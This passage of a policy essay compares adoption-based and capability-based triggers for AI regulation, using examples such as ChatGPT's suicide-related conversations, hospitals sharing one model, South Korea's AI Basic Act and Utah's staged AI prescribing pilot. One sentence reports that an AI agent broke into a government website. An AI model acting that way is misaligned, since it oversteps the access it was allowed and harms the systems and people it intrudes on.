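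This figure counts people at risk, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them probably had such thoughts before they opened the app, and a good answer may have helped some of them. The harm depends on how often the chatbot responds badly. OpenAI tested an updated model on conversations about suicide and self-harm that were chosen to be difficult, and found that it answered as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. If the model failed 9% of the time across the whole group, about 108,000 people a week would get a poor answer. The true rate is probably much lower because most conversations are easier than those in the test, but even 1% would mean 12,000 people a week.

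| Weekly users | People showing signs of planning (0.15%) | Poor answers at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 | 1 or 2 |
| 10 million | 15,000 | 150 |
| 800 million | 1.2 million | 12,000 |

Capability thresholds would miss a company that served 800 million people with a small, cheap model. They do cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI's leading models pass them. Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover the small model would also bring in thousands of models that hardly anyone uses. The number of users is a better trigger in this case, as it is for the political bias that worries Röttger and colleagues.

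What an adoption trigger covers depends on which users the law counts. The DSA covers only ChatGPT's search function, and someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide may never prompt a web search. A law aimed at harm from such conversations would have to count everyone who talks to the chatbot.

### Many institutions relying on one model

Neither trigger handles shared dependence well. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, because the crash hit many organisations that other people depend on.

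An AI model could fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and each model has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the hospitals use separate models that fail independently, about ten hospitals have a failure in an average year, and their neighbours can take the patients. If they all use the same model, all 1,000 fail together in one year out of 100 on average. Both cases average ten failures a year, but when every hospital fails at once, there is nowhere to send the patients.

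A capability trigger would miss a model used by 1,000 hospitals if it were no better than its rivals. Adoption triggers would probably miss it too. If 2,000 people used it at each hospital, it would have 2 million users, far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million. Under the AI Act's criteria, it would have 1,000 business users, a tenth of the number at which the Act presumes a high impact on the market. Lowering that number to 1,000 would cover the hospital model, but it would also cover a model used by 1,000 bakeries.

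Röttger and colleagues recognise that a model can pose a systemic risk because of where people use it, such as in healthcare or finance, but leave this risk out of their proposal. The right measure for it is the share of institutions in one critical sector that use the model. For example, a rule might apply once a fifth of a country's emergency departments rely on the same model for the same decision.

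The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already lets financial supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical after considering how many financial institutions rely on it and how easily they could replace it. The hard part of applying a similar test to AI models would be finding out who relies on which model. Forty hospitals might buy software from 40 different companies without knowing that all 40 products use the same model.

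## Ways to combine the two triggers

Hospitals that share one model pose a problem for either trigger. But many systems that one trigger misses are ones the other catches, so legislators can close a lot of gaps by using both. They can combine them in four main ways:

- Either: the duties apply to any system that passes the adoption threshold or the capability threshold.
- Both: the duties apply only to a system that passes the two thresholds together.
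- Filter: a cheap measurement decides which systems must undergo a more expensive one.
- Matched duties: passing the capability threshold brings one set of duties, and passing the adoption threshold brings another.

### Either threshold or both

An "either" rule applies once a system passes one threshold, while a "both" rule applies only after it passes the second. If a model reaches the pass mark on a hacking test in month 4 and 45 million users in month 15, a "both" rule applies 11 months later than an "either" rule. A "both" rule is also easier to avoid, because a firm only has to stay below one threshold, whichever is easier, instead of both.

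The drawback of an "either" rule is its breadth. Suppose 1,000 AI products are on sale, of which 20 pass the adoption threshold, 50 pass the capability threshold and 10 pass both. An "either" rule covers 60 products and a "both" rule covers 10. A regulator with enough staff to supervise 20 products closely could enforce only the "both" rule.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating a model when either trigger is met, since the Commission can designate models below the compute threshold partly because of how many users they have. California's SB 53 is closer to requiring both, since its full duties depend on compute and revenue, though revenue is only a rough substitute for adoption.

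### One measurement as a filter

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose using training compute only as a filter to select models for a closer look. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a thorough test costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $500 million. If a compute filter selects 80 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones, testing costs fall to $40 million, but 2 dangerous models go untested.

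A second filter can catch some of the models the first one misses. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests one threshold for general ability and others for particular dangers, any of which would be sufficient by itself. If a separate filter for biology models added 20 models and caught one of the two missed, it would cost another $10 million. The paper also suggests that regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt models that a filter catches by mistake. This works only if the regulator can hire people with that knowledge.

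Regulators can't use user numbers to choose which models to test before release, because those numbers only exist afterward. They could use them to choose products for slower studies that need many users anyway, such as studies of whether people become dependent on a companion app.

### Duties matched to each trigger

The two triggers can be combined by giving each its own duties. Developers of highly capable models would have to test them before release, protect their parameters and control their use inside the company. Companies with widely used products would have to monitor harm, protect children and other vulnerable users, report incidents and give data to researchers. Both sets would apply to ChatGPT, which is widely used and runs on highly capable models. Matching duties to triggers avoids requirements that don't address the risk, such as a complaints form for a model that attacks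 other networks during testing.

The table compares the two triggers, alone and combined, for four systems. The adoption trigger applies at 45 million monthly users and follows the DSA's procedure. The capability trigger uses hacking and biology tests at the end of training, even for models that the developer will not release. Only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological data, are tested. The companion app's small model falls below this threshold, and the other three systems score high enough to activate the capability trigger.

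| System | Adoption only | Capability only | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model used only in-house | Never | End of training | End of training | Never |
| Open-weight model months behind the frontier | Probably never | Before publication | Before publication | Probably never |
| Companion app on a small model, 50 million users | About 9 months after passing 45 million | Never | About 9 months after passing 45 million | Never |
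| Biology model, 2,000 users | Never | End of training | End of training | Never |
| Cost to harmless products | Full duties for popular, harmless apps | Tests for harmless models above the filter | Both of these costs | Very low |

The "both" rule covers none of the four cases. These are hard cases, and every rule in the table would eventually cover a frontier chatbot with 200 million users. But the "both" rule would add little to existing oversight, since a product that is both powerful and popular is the easiest for regulators to notice.

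The "either" rule catches all four, but it catches the companion app late. If the app grew by 20% a month, it would have passed China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users about 34 months before it reached 50 million. The capability column is also optimistic because it depends on the law reaching models before release, which is disputed in the EU, and on testers removing an open-weight model's safeguards before they test it.

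An "either" rule with a single set of heavy duties would treat a weather assistant with 50 million users like the companion app, and might make its developer secure a small model that is of no use to a thief. Matched duties would cover the same four systems as the "either" rule but require only monitoring and reports from the weather company. China limits this unnecessary burden in another way, by applying its user thresholds only to services that offer emotional interaction.

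### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses a "both" rule for safety duties and an "either" rule for a much lighter duty. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, reports that the safety duties apply only to systems that meet three conditions together:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations in training.
- The system uses the most advanced AI technology.
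- It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Providers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. Draft rules from September 2025 gave providers three months to file after confirmation that a system is covered, one month after a material change and seven days after a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

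Only the compute condition has a numerical threshold, so a provider well above 10^26 operations can still dispute whether it meets the other two. When the law took effect, the government believed that no existing model met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Public estimates had put two models above 10^26 operations by April 2025, so officials either doubted those estimates or thought the other conditions excluded the models.

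The Act uses revenue and user numbers for a different purpose. A foreign provider with no address in Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these tests, as Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) explains:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
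- It averaged more than 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- The government has already fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The representative files the safety results, asks the ministry whether a system needs stricter controls, and helps carry out those controls. The total-revenue and user tests resemble those in Korea's privacy law, but the AI-revenue test is new, according to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*.

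The AI-revenue test is by far the easiest to meet. At $20 a month, 27,500 subscribers bring in $6.6 million a year, so the user test matters mainly for free services. Under the user test, a free chatbot that passes 1 million daily users in January is not covered until the following January, and only if it still has that many users in the autumn. This delay does little harm because appointing a representative is cheap, but the same test would work badly for safety duties.

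A third part of the Act applies to "high-impact" AI, regardless of its capability or adoption. High-impact systems are those that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in listed areas such as drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils. A diagnostic tool used on only 50 patients can therefore count. Providers must plan for risks, be able to explain results, keep a human in charge and store records for five years.

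This part may have a gap for systems that a company uses itself. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won gives the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applicants. The Act covers companies that "provide" AI, so the bank could argue that it provides only loans, and it might then not have to tell applicants that an AI assessed them. Kang asked the government to rule out that reading, but did not claim that the Act exempts such banks. Counting users would not solve this, because the applicants do not use the system, even if the bank rejects 100,000 of them.

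Critics attack the law from opposite sides. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls the compute threshold blunt and prefers oversight based on how systems perform. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, calls the framework "largely an empty shell", because few models will reach a threshold ten times the EU's, the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and fines are on hold (for at least a year). Min also thinks the tests for who must appoint a local representative exempt all but the largest technology companies, which seems wrong because the AI-revenue test is so low. But the point about fines is strong, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training would hardly notice a $20,000 fine.

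### Regulating the firm

Some of the difficulty comes from attaching duties to models, which change every few months. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to companies instead. Its sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a law could instead use spending on computing power or combine the two.

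One reason is that counting training operations requires more and more arbitrary decisions. Lawmakers have to decide whether to count a run that crashed and restarted, or an experiment that did not improve the model. If a model keeps learning while people use it, lawmakers also have to decide whether that use is training. Two American states could answer differently, so the same model would be covered in one and not in the other.

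Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue against triggers based on dangerous abilities, because developers have a reason not to look for such abilities if finding one brings heavier duties. The objection is serious because the public depends on the companies for most of what it knows about their models. A spending trigger removes that reason, since the duties apply whatever the tests show.

Some risks also do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, overlook a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Similarly, American law often regulates banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs are different, since a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what the company does later.

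A rule that applies to firms would also close the gap in SB 53 under which most of Anthropic's 2026 models need no report. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the rule could require a covered company to report regularly on any new danger in its models, so nobody would need to decide what counts as a new model. They also describe a hybrid, in which a developer that has trained one model above a compute threshold has duties for all its activities.

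A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that this would be obvious. A large technology company that booked some of its AI research as ordinary product development would be harder to spot.

The more serious objection is that small firms can build powerful models. A start-up that spent $5 million on distilling a leading model would reach only 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold. The biology model with 2,000 users and the companion app would probably fall below it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a rule for firms may be inadequate once dangerous abilities spread, and admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They still think the largest developers would need special oversight,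 and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

A spending trigger therefore suits company-wide duties, such as security and the control of internal models, but it needs a capability trigger alongside it to cover everyone else. Australia may follow a similar path. 김 reports that the Australian government plans to require independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier AI companies that do business there, after OpenAI notified it in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government has not yet set the criteria.

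### Permission that grows in stages

All of these designs add duties when a system passes a threshold, but a regulator can also start with strict conditions and relax them as evidence arrives. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews prescriptions afterwards for the next 400 patients, and then checks a weekly sample.

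The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the permission to 12 months and to the activities in the company's approved proposal. All parties must sign any change to the proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's output.

The rule of three, which drug regulators use for trials, gives an upper limit on the rate of serious mistakes at each stage. If the doctor finds none among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so up to about 12 of the next 400 might get a bad prescription. A doctor who reviews those cases soon afterwards can still contact the patients. After 500 patients without a mistake, the highest plausible rate is 0.6%.

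The weekly sample is much weaker. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, perhaps because an update made it worse. A doctor who checks 20 cases a week has an 18% chance of finding a mistake in any given week and would take about five and a half weeks on average to find one. By then, about 55 patients would have received a bad prescription. Drawing more of the sample from unusual cases would help, as would returning to full review after every major update.

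A product can still grow quickly under staged permission. Suppose each stage allows five times as many patients as the one before, and a product advances only if the last stage had no serious mistakes. After N patients without a serious mistake, the highest plausible rate is 3/N. The next stage has 5N patients, so at every stage about 15 people at most would plausibly come to harm. Starting from 100 patients, the tenth stage would have room for more than 50 million. But the patient count alone is not evidence of safety, and a company that advanced merely by reaching 500 patients would be rewarded for finding customers.

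Staged permission limits the number of uses while regulators learn how much harm each use causes, whereas an adoption trigger adds duties as use grows. The choice between them depends on whether the uncertainty is about the harm per use or the combined effect of many uses. Staged permission is right when mistakes show up quickly in individual cases, someone competent checks those cases, and regulators can require permission before the first sale. Driverless cars fit these conditions fairly well, although the American limit of 2,500 exempted vehicles does not rise automatically with a good safety record.

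An adoption trigger is right when each use seems harmless but widespread use is dangerous, as with a chatbot's political bias. A doctor who reviewed 500 conversations with a biased chatbot might find nothing alarming in any of them. An adoption trigger is also right when there are too many products to approve one by one.

Some products need both triggers. If Nolla's AI prescribed antibiotic creams to a million people, each prescription might be correct while the total made bacteria more resistant. Regulators could reasonably loosen checks on individual prescriptions as the AI proved reliable, while requiring the company to do more to study resistance as its number of patients grew. Neither approach handles deliberate misuse well. The first 500 customers of a hacking tool may all be honest, so regulators would need to test the tool's capabilities before the first stage.

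### Changing the threshold and the quantity

Any of these rules will go out of date, so a law has to specify who may change them. A number in a statute can outlast the conditions that justified it, as the percentages in American cable law did. The DSA adjusts its threshold by formula when the population changes, which is predictable and hard to lobby against. But the formula changes only the number, so the Commission would still have to count human users even if AI agents did most of the work on a platform.

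The quantity a threshold measures can also become outdated, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes about training compute. Lowering the threshold would not fix this, because the rule would then also cover many weak models. A threshold that follows the leading models adjusts itself, but its coverage depends on the pace of progress. A rule that covers every system less than a year behind the leader would cover very few systems if progress slowed.

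South Korea divides the power among several levels. The Act ties the safety duties to a compute threshold, and the government sets the number in a decree, according to the law firm Cooley. Ministry notices cover procedure, and non-binding guidelines suggest methods. The government can change a decree fairly quickly. The ministry published amendments on 21 May 2026 that were due to take effect on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), though they mainly concerned support for the industry.

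Even guidelines, the lowest level, can move the threshold in practice. The draft guidelines offered three ways to measure training compute: a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate and hardware logs. A developer might calculate 9 × 10^25 operations from the size of its model and data, while logs that include crashed runs show 1.1 × 10^26. In that case, whoever chooses the method decides whether the duties apply.

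A power to update the rule also does little if officials don't have to use it. The Korean Act lets the government add new areas to the list of high-impact AI by decree, but Min reports that the ministry chose not to add any in its draft. A law could require officials to publish a review every year and give reasons if they leave the rule unchanged.

The European Commission has broader powers, since it can change the AI Act's compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. This is useful because the best measure keeps changing, but a new indicator can cover firms that had no reason to expect it. One compromise would borrow from American drug law, which lets officials ban a dangerous new substance for two years while they gather evidence. A regulator could add a new measure, such as the computation a company uses to run its agents, for two years, after which it would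 lapse unless legislators had confirmed it. During that time the measure should impose only light duties, such as reporting, so that a badly chosen one would create some paperwork for firms and show regulators which firms it covers.
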